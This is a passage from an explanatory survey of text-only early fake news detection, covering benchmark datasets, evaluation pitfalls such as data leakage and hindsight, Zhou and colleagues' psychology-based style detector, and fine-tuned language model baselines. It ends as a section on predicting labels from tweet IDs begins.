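# Early Fake News Detection from Text, and the Fine-Grained Reasoning Detectors That Followed

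## What early detection means and how it is tested

Fake news detection is the use of a computer program to judge whether a news article is true or fake. In this literature, "fake news" means an article that is verifiably false, and stricter definitions add that its author intended to deceive. Early detection means making this judgment while the article is new, before many people have shared it, argued over it or refuted it. In the strictest version, called text-only detection, the program has only the headline and the body text.

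The human alternatives to automated detection are either inaccurate or slow. *Fake News Early Detection* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of more than 100 experiments in which people told truth from deception 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Professional fact-checkers do much better, but a verification usually takes them three days or more, according to *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages of spreading* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2018).

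### Three stages, and why the third is too late

Zhou and colleagues describe three stages that an article passes through: someone writes it, an outlet publishes it, and people spread it on social media. Many successful detectors analyze how an article spreads, so they have no data until the third stage has begun.

Fake news does some of its harm before a late verdict arrives. The more often people encounter a claim, the more they tend to believe it, which psychologists call the validity effect. Beliefs are also hard to dislodge once formed. People favour information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias), rely too heavily on the first account they heard (anchoring), and reject new evidence because it contradicts an established view (the Semmelweis reflex). A correct verdict two days after publication is therefore less useful than the same verdict at publication, even if the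 later one is easier to get right. Fake stories can also reach a large audience. In the critical months of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the twenty most-discussed fake election stories drew about 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments on Facebook, compared with 7.4 million for the top twenty from 19 major news sites.

### What researchers mean by "early"

Papers on early detection do not agree on what the word means, and the differences matter more than they look.

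Zhou and colleagues define an early detector as one that uses no propagation data, meaning no record of who shared, replied to or commented on the article. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use the same condition in *Ahead of the Spread* and call it stage 0. Only a detector that meets this condition can run at the moment of publication.

A looser usage allows the first hours of spread. How many hours varies a great deal. Shu, Wang and Liu (2017), in *Beyond News Contents*, tested their detector with between 12 and 96 hours of social activity, while *Hy-DeFake* (2023) started at 2 hours and went up to 72. Zhao and colleagues looked at the shape of the sharing network five hours after the first re-post. Even a zero on this scale can mislead. Monti and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, cut the record off at every hour from 0 to 24, but their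 zero-hour detector still saw the first tweet and the profile of the user who posted it. (Its performance jumped once an hour of spread became visible.)

Other experiments count interactions instead of hours. Besides stage 0, Gu and colleagues test detectors on the earliest 10% and 30% of the interactions each article eventually received. Researchers can calculate these cutoffs because they have the full record, but a platform can't do so for a live story because it doesn't know how many interactions the story will eventually receive.

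In *News Labeling as Early as Possible* (2019), Ramezani, Omranpour and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a detector that processes posts about a story one at a time until it has enough to label the story. This takes about 5 posts on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, and about 20 on Twitter. They also dispute Liu and Wu's claim to detect fakes with around 90% accuracy within five minutes. As Ramezani and colleagues understand the method, it uses the same number of posts for every story, set to the average number that appear in the first five minutes, so a story that spreads slowly might take hours to reach that number.

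Some datasets have too few timestamps for these tests. Zhou and Zafarani (2019), in *Network-based Fake News Detection*, simulated an early stage by keeping a random share of the spreaders, or of the links between them. A random tenth of a finished network includes people who arrived at the end, so the test shows how the method handles a sparse network rather than one that has just begun to form. Zhou and Zafarani say their method can hardly work before an article has spread.

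Finally, "early" sometimes means "from few examples". Zhou and colleagues reduced the number of articles their detector learned from, and in another experiment let it read only the headline and a few randomly chosen paragraphs. Both are reasonable tests for a detector that may face an unfamiliar kind of hoax, but neither involves time. The researchers acknowledge that choosing articles by publication date would have been more appropriate, and explain that the datasets did not give full dates.

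### Four kinds of evidence

What a detector can identify at publication depends on the evidence it uses. *Style*, meaning word choice, grammar, tone and layout, is present in the article from the start.

*Knowledge* means comparing an article's claims with what is already on record. Older systems did this by extracting triples such as (Donald Trump, profession, president) and looking them up in a knowledge graph, a large database of such facts. But news reports facts that the database does not contain yet. A lookup can also show only that a statement is false, not whether the author intended to deceive. Newer systems search the web or query a large language model, which partly solves the problem of missing facts but creates others, discussed below.

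*Spread* is the pattern of sharing. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) represents it as a news cascade, a tree with the first sharer at the root and a branch for each person who passed the article on. *Reader response* is the comments people write about the article. A credible user's comment that the story is fake is a strong signal, but such comments are rare. Gu and colleagues filtered the comments in three datasets for any interpretation or attempt at verification, and fewer than 6% passed in each dataset. Neither spread nor response exists when an outlet publishes an article, so a detector that uses them at that point has to generate them.

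### How a detector learns

Nearly all the detectors in this field are classifiers, which are programs that take a description of an item (usually a long list of numbers) and return a label (here "fake" or "true"). A classifier learns by adjusting its internal settings on a *training set* of articles with known labels until its answers mostly match those labels. Researchers then score it on a *test set* of articles not used in training. Many also use a *validation set* to choose between versions of the program. Gu and colleagues divide their articles 7:1:2 between training, validation and test.

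When there are few articles, the test score depends partly on how they happen to be divided between training and testing. In *cross-validation*, the researcher splits the data into, for example, five equal parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats until each part has been the test once, and averages the scores. Zhou and colleagues do this with 240 political articles, so each test part holds 48, and a single article changes the score on that part by about two percentage points.

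A classifier can process text only after the words are converted to numbers. A *word embedding* is a list of numbers for each word, learned from the words that appear near it, so "doctor" and "physician" end up with similar lists. Early embeddings such as Word2Vec give a word the same list wherever it appears, and a simple detector averages the lists over an article.

*BERT*, a language model that Google released in 2018, represents the same word with different numbers depending on the sentence. It learned by guessing hidden words in a very large body of text. Researchers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on labelled news articles.

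BERT relies on a calculation called *attention*. For each word i, the model works out a weight a(i,j) for every word j in the passage, with the weights adding up to 1, and forms a new description of word i as the weighted sum

new(i) = a(i,1)·v(1) + a(i,2)·v(2) + … + a(i,n)·v(n),

where v(j) is a list of numbers standing for word j. A large weight means that word j contributes heavily to how the model represents word i. The same device can weigh sentences, comments or pieces of evidence against each other.

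### The datasets

Researchers in this area repeatedly use two English datasets and a loosely related group of Chinese ones. The English datasets come from *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018), a repository built around two fact-checking websites.

The dataset labels political news as fake or real based on the rulings of PolitiFact's journalists and outside experts. GossipCop scored celebrity stories from 0 to 10, and Shu and colleagues counted anything below 5 as fake. Almost 90% of the scores fell below 5, which left few real stories, so they took their real celebrity news from another site, E! Online, and treated everything it published as true, though nobody had checked the articles individually. A classifier could do well on GossipCop by learning E! Online's house style, which would be a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the dataset's labels but has no real bearing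 on truth.

When an original page had disappeared, the team looked for an archived copy or used Google to find the most closely related article. GossipCop often did not link to the story it was debunking, so the team deleted words such as "NOT" from GossipCop's headline to reconstruct a likely original, then searched for that. Some of the "fake" texts may therefore come from a different page than the one the fact-checkers judged.

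Zhao and colleagues take their fake stories from cases that Weibo investigated and confirmed as fake. Their real stories come mostly from officially verified accounts, such as those of government bodies and newspapers, so the type of account can also become a shortcut for telling the two apart. To check for this, they repeated the analysis on real news from unofficial accounts, and the differences between fake and real news remained.

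Two papers that both report results "on PolitiFact" have often used different articles:

| Dataset as used by | Fake | Real | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, Zhou and colleagues | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| PolitiFact, Shu and colleagues | 432 | 624 | 41% |
| PolitiFact, Gu and colleagues | 391 | 350 | 53% |
| PolitiFact with full spread, Gu and colleagues | 199 | 290 | 41% |
| GossipCop, Shu and colleagues | 5,323 | 16,817 | 24% |
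| GossipCop, Gu and colleagues | 2,387 | 7,963 | 23% |
| GossipCop with full spread, Gu and colleagues | 1,969 | 3,714 | 35% |
| Weibo, Ramezani and colleagues | 2,313 | 2,351 | 50% |
| Weibo, Gu and colleagues | 2,772 | 1,935 | 59% |
| Weibo, Zhao and colleagues | 1,701 | 492 | 78% |

A gap of a point or two between scores from different papers means very little, because two papers can use different data under the same dataset name. Shu and colleagues kept adding to their repository after its release. Twitter's rules forbid them to share the tweets themselves, so they distribute web addresses and tweet IDs, and each team downloads whatever still exists. The surviving tweets are not a random sample. Zhao and colleagues found that users in Japanese Twitter data often deleted their tweets later, particularly those carrying fake news. Teams also filter the data to suit their methods, for example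 by keeping only articles with a complete record of spread. The name "Weibo" also covers separate collections. In Ramezani and colleagues' collection, the items are events, averaging 804 posts each, while in Gu and colleagues' they are single news items with a picture attached.

### Scores, and what they hide

Four measures appear in almost every paper. Take "fake" as the thing the detector is looking for:

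- **Accuracy** is the share of all articles that the detector labels correctly.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged articles that really are fake.
- **Recall** is the share of fake articles that the detector flags.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low whenever either of the two is low.

Some papers report macro-F1, which is the F1 for fake articles averaged with the F1 for true ones.

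Precision depends on how common fakes are, so a detector's test scores can differ from its performance in practice. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 articles are fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of true articles. It flags 18 fake articles, but also 98 of the 980 true ones. Only about 16% of its 116 flags are correct, and its F1 is 0.26.

On 500 fake and 500 true articles, the same detector raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.90. At GossipCop's proportion of fakes, about 24%, its precision would be roughly 74%. Precision changes here only because the proportion of fakes does. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change, since it is 90% in all three cases. In the earlier 1,000-article example, a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 98%.

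The 2% in this example is an assumption. Zhou and colleagues remark that few studies give the real ratio of fake to true news, and it surely differs between a national newspaper's website and an anonymous social media feed. But the direction of the effect is certain, and it shows up in experiments. When Zhou and Zafarani varied the mix of fake and true stories in their PolitiFact data, F1 ranged from about 0.65 to 0.93. If 2% of stories are fake, the hypothetical detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to below 2%, without missing any more fakes, for half its alarms to be right.

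### Three ways the future gets into a test

A test of early detection is fair only if everything the detector uses existed when the article came out. This is hard to arrange because researchers build their tests years later. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook removed posts making this claim in April 2020 but allowed them again on 27 May 2021, after the available information had changed.

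Most papers split their data at random, which can put articles about the same event in both the training and test sets. If six websites run the same hoax about a politician's death, five copies may land in the training set and the sixth in the test set, where the classifier need only recognise the politician's name. A topic or date that happens to go with one label can help a classifier in much the same way. On the day the hoax was published, a detector would have had no labelled copies to learn from, so the remedy is to split the data by date. Lu and Setiawan train on the oldest 80% of their claims and keep the newest for validation and testing. They also dropped 11 records whose written verdicts duplicated ones in the training data. Ramezani and colleagues found that the published code of a rival detector had learned its embeddings from the training and test data together, and they corrected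 it before comparing results.

**Search results dated after publication.** A detector that searches the web for evidence today will find pages written after the article appeared. Lu and Setiawan measured the effect on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims (single statements, not whole articles) with web evidence. Of the 2,232 pieces of evidence they could reliably date, 419 (19%) were newer than the claim. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open language model, classified 78.2% of the claims correctly when given only evidence from before each claim and 84.4% when given all the evidence, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding.

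Hindsight does not account for all of that gain. For 54% of the claims, Lu and Setiawan could find no evidence with an early enough date, so the comparison was between some evidence and none. For the other claims, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, where little of the evidence was newer than the claims, the gain disappeared. How much hindsight inflates a detector's score depends on how the test's makers gathered the evidence.

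Even after the fact-check of a claim is removed from the evidence, its verdict can still leak in from other pages. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (Chrysidis et al., 2024) points out that other organisations check the same claims and other websites repeat the verdicts. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) looked for leaked verdicts by matching web addresses and telltale phrases, but this filter also caught pages without a verdict, such as opinion pieces complaining about fake news in general. Filtering by date is cleaner where dates are available. *LiveFact* (2026), a benchmark for language models, provides three versions of the evidence, which end three days before the headline date, on that date, and three days after it.

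Large language models are trained on enormous collections of web text, which for an old story may already include reports of whether the story was true. Filtering search results by date doesn't prevent this, because the model doesn't need to search. To test for such memories, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 claims without any evidence, then gave it the same claims with people's names, places and dates blanked out. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true, but rated the same claim as certainly false once the names were removed.

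Blanking out names also makes a claim harder to judge on its merits, so they repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the events. Its recognition of true claims improved, which makes memory the likelier explanation for the drop in Qwen. The evidence is strongest for true stories. A model trained on a debunking should also find the fake story easier to identify, but this experiment is poorly suited to showing this because Qwen tends to answer "false" when it is unsure.

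Testing only on articles newer than the model's training text would avoid the problem, but no one knows exactly when that text ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that the real cutoff often differs a good deal from the release date, and that many models have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. The cutoff can't be later than the release date, so articles published after release are safe to use, but most of PolitiFact and GossipCop is far older.

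## Detecting fake news by writing style: the theory-driven model of Zhou and colleagues

A detector that judges an article only by its writing style can check it as soon as it is published. Zhou and colleagues proposed such a detector in 2019 and revised it in 2020. Researchers had already tried many measures of style, most of them chosen from experience. Zhou and colleagues took many of theirs from psychological theories of lying, partly so that people could understand why the detector flagged an article.

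### Theories of lying

The oldest of these theories is the Undeutsch hypothesis, which holds that an account of a real experience differs in style and quality from an invented one. It comes from Udo Undeutsch's 1967 handbook chapter on judging whether statements are credible. According to *reality monitoring*, a theory from 1981, accounts of real events contain more detail about what someone saw, heard or felt. *Four-factor theory*, from the same year, holds that lies differ from the truth in the emotion and thinking they express. In *information manipulation theory*, deceivers often give far too much information or far too little.

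For headlines, Zhou and colleagues used George Loewenstein's 1994 theory of curiosity. A clickbait headline creates an *information gap* between what readers know and what it hints at, and readers click to close that gap. One fake story from the 2016 US campaign promised a leaked email that was "Worse Than Anyone Could Have Imagined". It received about 754,000 reactions, shares and comments on Facebook in three months.

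Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists developed most of these theories for other kinds of deception, or for clickbait. This could matter because someone who copies a fake article from another website, perhaps believing it, isn't inventing anything. It isn't obvious how the psychology of lying would affect such a text. The theories are also imprecise. The Undeutsch hypothesis holds that true and false accounts differ but doesn't specify how, and information manipulation theory allows deceptive accounts to contain either too much information or too little. The theories guide the choice of what to count, and the classifier learns from labelled articles which counts indicate a fake.

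### How a sentence becomes numbers

Zhou and colleagues illustrate part of the method with a sentence from a fake article: "The CIA confirmed Russian interference in the presidential election."

The simplest features are word frequencies. The program counts each word and divides by the length of the article:

frequency of word j in article i = (times j appears in i) ÷ (total words in i)

If this sentence were the whole article, "the" would score 2/9 and "CIA" 1/9. Dividing by length stops long articles from scoring high on every word. The scores don't capture word order, so "Russian interference confirmed the CIA" would get the same scores as "the CIA confirmed Russian interference".

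The next features describe grammar. The program tags each word with its part of speech and uses the share of each tag as a feature. A parser, a program that works out how words group into phrases, then turns each sentence into a tree. Each branching of the tree is a *rewrite rule*. For example, NP → DT JJ NN describes a noun phrase made of a determiner, an adjective and a noun, such as "the presidential election". Rules at the tips of the tree introduce single words, as in NNP → 'CIA', where NNP stands for a proper noun. The program counts rules the same way it counts words.

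The parser wrongly tagged "confirmed" in this sentence as a past participle, as in "the confirmed reports", and placed it inside a noun phrase, which left the sentence without a main verb. Such mistakes add noise to the counts, including the count of past participles, which were among the five most informative tags in both datasets Zhou and colleagues used.

The theories enter at the level of meaning, where the program computes 116 features. Most of them come from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a commercial dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. For the body of the article there are 72 features in four groups:

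| Group | Features | What the program measures | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 30 | Slang, swearing and fillers; share of unrepeated words; biased words; verbs such as "announce" and "observe" | Undeutsch hypothesis |
| Sentiment | 13 | Positive, negative, anxious, angry and sad words; average sentiment | Four-factor theory |
| Quantity | 7 | Number of characters, words, sentences and paragraphs; average lengths | Information manipulation theory |
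| Specificity | 22 | Words for thinking ("because", "perhaps", "always") and for seeing, hearing and feeling | Reality monitoring, four-factor theory |

The other 44 features describe the headline. They include stock clickbait phrases such as "will blow your mind", readability formulas, emotional words, and counts of quotation marks, question marks and exclamation marks. Two of them measure how well the headline matches the article. For one of these, the program averages the word embeddings of the headline into a single list of numbers h, does the same for the body to get b, and computes the cosine

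similarity = (h · b) ÷ (|h| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The other uses embeddings of whole sentences. A headline that promises something the article doesn't deliver should score low.

The last level is rhetorical structure, the way one statement explains, supports or qualifies another. The example, a longer passage, mentions a newspaper story about the CIA and then claims that, "if 100% true", the courts can "PUT HILLARY IN THE WHITE HOUSE!" A second parser finds an elaboration, an attribution ("They're saying") and a condition ("if 100% true"), and the share of each relation becomes a feature. The capital letters and the exclamation mark, which a human reader would notice first, don't affect any of the 116 meaning features, because the program ignores capitals and counts exclamation marks only in headlines.

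All these numbers go to a standard classifier. Zhou and colleagues tried five, and XGBoost gave their best result. It builds a series of small decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the features. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

### The scores

Zhou and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test the model on 240 articles from PolitiFact and 180 from BuzzFeed, with equal numbers of fake and true stories in each set. The model correctly classified 89.2% of the PolitiFact articles and 87.9% of the BuzzFeed articles.

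The strongest competitor was the hybrid detector of Shu, Wang and Liu, which combines the text with data about publishers and about the users who spread each story. It scored 87.8% and 86.4% on the two datasets. Castillo and colleagues' model, which used only information from social media, reached about 79% on both. The best text-only competitor was a linguistic model that Pérez-Rosas and colleagues published in 2017, which scored 81.1% and 75.5%. It already used word sequences, rewrite rules, LIWC categories and readability formulas. Averaged word embeddings reached only about 70%.

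Zhou and colleagues also tested the levels separately and in combination. These are the accuracies with XGBoost:

| Features | PolitiFact | BuzzFeed |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Rewrite rules | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| Meaning (116 features) | 74.5% | 72.2% |
| Rhetorical relations | 62.1% | 65.8% |
| Words and grammar | 85.8% | 84.5% |
| Everything except meaning | 86.8% | 84.8% |
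| Everything except rhetorical relations | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| Everything | 86.5% | 85.5% |

In both datasets, fake articles differed from real ones in meaning and style. They contained more swearing, more emotional words and a larger share of unrepeated verbs, but fewer reporting verbs such as "announce". They had shorter words and longer sentences. Their headlines were longer, matched the body less well, and covered a wider range of sentiment, leaning slightly negative. Zhou and colleagues also ran the headlines through an existing clickbait detector and found that high clickbait scores were more common among fake articles. They caution that an article with these traits isn't necessarily fake.

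Words for thinking and perceiving barely distinguished fake articles from true ones. This counts against reality monitoring and the part of four-factor theory that deals with thinking. One possible reason for the result is that reporters rarely write about their own experiences. A hoax can easily include sights and sounds that an accurate account of a budget vote may lack.

The scores for the smaller groups of body features are too noisy to rank the theories. On PolitiFact, XGBoost reached 66.7% with the quality features, 62.5% with sentiment, 62.5% with specificity and 58.3% with quantity. Every accuracy in this set of results is a whole multiple of 1/48, which suggests that they come from a single test set of 48 articles rather than an average over five test sets. If so, XGBoost classified two more articles correctly with the quality features than with the sentiment features.

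### Testing the claim

The text-only model slightly outperformed one that also used data on how articles spread. It led by 1.4 points on PolitiFact, or three to four articles out of 240, and by about three articles out of 180 on BuzzFeed. By a rough calculation, chance alone could move a score of 89.2% on 240 articles by about four points in either direction, so the two detectors are effectively tied. The text-only model's lead over the detector of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues is more convincing, at 19 articles on PolitiFact and 22 on BuzzFeed.

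A tie would still be a good result for early detection, since the hybrid can't use its social data until people have shared the story. But the 89.2% is for a version of the model without the rhetorical features. With all four levels, the model scored 86.5% and 85.5%, slightly below the hybrid on both datasets. Zhou and colleagues compared 16 combinations of features and reported the best one as their model, and they describe no separate validation set for making that choice. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. However, the same combination came first on both datasets, which would be less likely if the ranking were pure luck.

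It is also unclear how much the psychology contributes. Adding the 116 meaning features to words and grammar raised accuracy by 3.4 points on both datasets. But when the rhetorical features were already included, adding the meaning features lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on PolitiFact and raised it by 0.7 on BuzzFeed. If the theories captured something that the other features miss, the gain should not depend so heavily on whether the rhetorical features, the weakest group, are included. Word frequencies alone, which have little to do with any theory of lying, reached 85.6% accuracy on PolitiFact and 82.3% on BuzzFeed.

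The most informative words on PolitiFact include "nominee", "hillary", "presidential", "debate" and "cnn". The BuzzFeed list includes "said", "university", "monday", "trump" and "york". "Said" is arguably a marker of style, because careful reporters attribute their claims. But "nominee" and "hillary" reflect the topics of one election campaign, and a classifier that relies on them has learned little that would help it detect a vaccine hoax four years later.

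The grammar features have the same problem. Rewrite rules did better than any other single level on PolitiFact, but this is weak evidence that fake news has its own sentence structure, because eight of the ten most informative rules there introduce a particular word or ending, such as NN → 'nominee' and VBD → 'said', and so repeat the word counts. The parser also made errors, tagging "hillary" as an adjective in one dataset and an adverb in the other. Words and rewrite rules supply on the order of a thousand features, compared with about a hundred for the other levels, while each training set held only 192 PolitiFact or 144 BuzzFeed articles. With so many features and so few articles, some words will match the labels by chance.

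### The two "early" experiments

The two experiments that Zhou and colleagues ran under the heading of early detection vary the amount of training data and text, not time.

With random subsets of the articles, the model's accuracy stayed around 80%, and it beat the other text-based methods at most subset sizes. But a random subset mixes older and newer articles, so the classifier could learn from articles published after the ones it was classifying.

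In the experiment with partial text, the model beat that of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues when only the headline was available and did about as well when paragraphs were included. Publishers release whole articles at once, so a detector used at publication would rarely have only a headline and three random paragraphs. The headline-only result is more practical because people often first see a story as a headline in a feed.

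### Earlier findings, and a reproduction

Horne and Adalı (2017) had already studied the style of fake news in *This Just In*. They found that fake articles were shorter than real ones, used simpler words and fewer quotations, and packed more into their titles. A classifier separated fake from real articles with 78% accuracy using four features of the title, and 71% using four features of the body. The test used only 75 articles of each kind, labeled by the reputation of the website rather than by checking each article.

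Shrestha and Spezzano (2021), in *Textual Characteristics of News Title and Body to Detect Fake News*, repeated the study on three larger collections with labels for individual articles: 838 from PolitiFact, 1,561 from BuzzFeedNews and 19,759 from GossipCop. In all three, fake articles were shorter, used less punctuation overall but more exclamation marks, and expressed more negative emotion in both title and body. Fake articles contained fewer quotation marks on BuzzFeedNews but more on the other two sets. Fake titles contained more stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), whereas Horne and Adalı had found fewer.

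The reproduction agrees with Zhou and colleagues on emotional language but not on sentence length. Real articles had longer sentences in two of the three collections, and the third showed no significant difference. Fake political articles did have a more varied vocabulary, in line with the finding that fake news repeats fewer words. But they were also shorter, which may partly explain the result, since there are fewer chances to repeat words in a short text.

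Whether titles or bodies are more revealing depends on the classifier. Shrestha and Spezzano report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake article a higher score than a random real one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On PolitiFact, the type of classifier that Horne and Adalı had used scored 0.833 with titles and 0.583 with bodies. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 0.867 with titles and 0.911 with bodies. Bodies also scored higher on GossipCop (0.782 against 0.715), but titles scored slightly higher on BuzzFeedNews (0.812 against 0.785). For the bodies of PolitiFact articles, psychological features scored 0.723, while stylistic features such as punctuation and parts of speech scored 0.882. The theory-based features of Zhou and colleagues were also weaker than plain counts.

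Style may be a better guide to the kind of publication than to the truth of a story. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites a study by Potthast and colleagues in which style separated hyperpartisan from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with only 0.46. The second figure is far below 0.89, though it isn't directly comparable with results on balanced data. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained classifiers on a larger corpus whose real articles all come from one news agency. They were almost perfect on that corpus but close to guessing on an independent set of claims, which is consistent with their having learned the agency's house style.

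True stories can also be written like fake ones. The celebrity site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it, and tabloid writing has much of the emotional, personal style that these detectors treat as a sign of fake news. But detectors may also misclassify true stories for reasons other than style. Lai found that two of four large language models wrongly flagged genuine entertainment news more often than genuine hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 points, and rewriting the entertainment stories in a sober style made little consistent difference.

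Machine-written news poses another problem for the theories, because there may be no human liar whose emotions or memories could affect the writing. Lai reports that Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, showed that style can help identify where a text came from but can't distinguish honest uses of a language model from deceptive ones.

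### Retests on other data

Two of the original researchers later compared hand-made features with a neural network. In *Linguistic-style-aware Neural Networks for Fake News Detection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that counting words and rules loses how they fit together. Two articles could use the same rewrite rules and still have very different structures. The paper's neural network keeps the whole tree, combining words into phrases, phrases into larger units, and those units into a representation of the document.

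They compared it with a classifier based on counts of words, tags, rewrite rules and rhetorical relations. On 2,029 articles about COVID-19, the counts gave an AUROC of 0.746 and the new network 0.866. On 3,536 short statements averaging 16 words, the figures were 0.577 and 0.896. The comparison left out the theory-based meaning features, so it is not a full retest of the 2019 model. It does show that word and grammar counts work badly on very short texts, where most of the counts are zero. Rhetorical structure again added little. For the long articles, removing it from the network lowered AUROC by one to three points, while removing the grammar lowered it by seven to nine.

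Hoy and Koulouri (2025) ran a harder test in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*. They trained classifiers on about 21,000 articles from 2020 and 2021, labelled by the reliability of the publisher, and tested them on articles shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had judged individually. Their five sets of hand-made style features cover parts of speech, punctuation, sentiment, readability and LIWC categories, and overlap heavily with those of Zhou and colleagues. The style-based classifiers averaged about 90% accuracy in cross-validation on the training collection, similar to the 2019 scores, but their accuracy fell by an average of 24 points on the Facebook articles.

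The best classifier using style alone scored 73% on equal numbers of fake and true articles, with only 34 features, mostly grammar and punctuation. Adding counts of advertisements and outgoing links, which are on the web page but not in the article's text, raised the best score to 75%. Hoy and Koulouri then kept the 33 features that had helped on both collections and reached 76%, but they had used Facebook articles to choose those features, so the last one-point gain isn't independent evidence that the selection helps. The most useful style feature was the number of exclamation marks, and words in capitals also ranked high. Zhou and colleagues' meaning features don't count either in the body text.

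Even the 73% may partly reflect publishers' website templates rather than the writing style of the articles, because Hoy and Koulouri kept all the text on each web page, including menus and other text outside the article. They did this because extracting only the article was unreliable across so many sites.

Larger models still did worse on new data. A fine-tuned version of LLaMA 3.2-1B, a small open language model, was perfect on the training collection but scored 71% on Facebook, close to the best style classifier but with different errors. The language model caught 95% of the fakes but labelled 53% of the true articles as fake, while the style classifier caught 73% and mislabelled 27% of the true articles.

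## Fine-tuned language models and the dates hidden in the benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues had to choose in advance which features of an article to count. A fine-tuned language model learns its own features from labelled examples, which usually raises its benchmark scores but also lets it pick up any shortcut in the data. Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) documented both effects in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*. Many papers at the time compared new detectors only with text classifiers older than BERT, so Pelrine and colleagues tested how well ordinary fine-tuned models performed.

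### From pre-trained model to classifier

Pre-training sets the millions of parameters (adjustable numbers) in a model such as BERT to useful values, and fine-tuning starts from those values.

The program puts a special marker in front of each text and runs both through the model. Because of attention, the marker's final list of numbers, h, draws on every word, so it can serve as a summary of the text. (Three of the nine models in the study summarise differently, for example by averaging over all the words.) A new layer turns h into a score for each label:

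z(fake) = w(fake) · h + b(fake)

z(true) = w(true) · h + b(true)

The scores then become a probability:

p(fake) = e^z(fake) ÷ (e^z(fake) + e^z(true))

The error, or *loss*, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. For a fake text, the loss is 0.11 if the model gives "fake" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to the next batch of texts.

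Pelrine and colleagues trained every parameter, including those inside the language model. They used batches of 32 texts and went through most datasets 50 times, but went through the much larger PolitiFact and GossipCop collections only twice. They didn't adjust the training settings for individual models.

### Nine models against specialised systems

The nine models vary widely in size. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer and slightly differently. BERTweet was pre-trained on 850 million tweets. ELMo is older than BERT and processes words in sequence instead of using attention. The scores below are macro-F1, averaged over five runs except in the last column. The PHEME columns cover tweets about breaking news.

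| Model | Parameters (millions) | PolitiFact | GossipCop | PHEME, random split | PHEME, unseen event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | – | 92.8 | 85.0 | 66.7 | 51.3 |
| Funnel Transformer | 468 | 86.4 | – | 79.4 | 28.7 |
| RoBERTa | 355 | 86.7 | 92.8 | 87.7 | 29.0 |
| COVID-Twitter-BERT | 340 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 84.6 | 27.9 |
| BERTweet | 135 | 88.5 | 92.6 | 81.8 | 29.0 |
| DeCLUTR | 125 | 36.6 | 43.3 | 83.7 | 30.2 |
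| BERT | 110 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 24.2 |
| ELMo | 94 | 83.1 | 92.0 | 65.8 | 30.3 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 71.1 | 29.4 |
| BERT-Tiny | 4 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 67.3 | 36.5 |

On GossipCop, RoBERTa beat the best earlier system by almost eight points. That system, by Han and colleagues, analysed how each story spread and who spread it, and used no text at all. Even BERT-Tiny, with about 1% of RoBERTa's parameters, scored higher. On PolitiFact the result went the other way. RoBERTa finished six points behind the best earlier system, which combined the articles with tweets about them, and BERTweet came closest at 88.5. (DeCLUTR's collapse on these two datasets is probably a failure of the shared training settings, and a bug destroyed the Funnel Transformer's GossipCop results.)

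We can learn little from these scores about detection at publication, because the models never processed the articles. Pelrine and colleagues had built their software for tweets, so they fine-tuned each model to label the tweets that mentioned an article, 467,000 of them for PolitiFact and 1.25 million for GossipCop. Each article then received the label the model gave to most of its tweets. They tested only articles with at least three tweets.

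The method is therefore based on content, but that content comes from posts people write after an article comes out, with no limit on how late. Pelrine and colleagues say they did not examine early detection. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that a new detector should beat a fine-tuned language model before anyone credits its more elaborate parts.

### Predicting the label from a tweet's ID

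Pelrine and colleagues noticed that time separated the labels surprisingly well in Twitter15 and Twitter16, two popular collections of rumours. They used a very simple test to check this.

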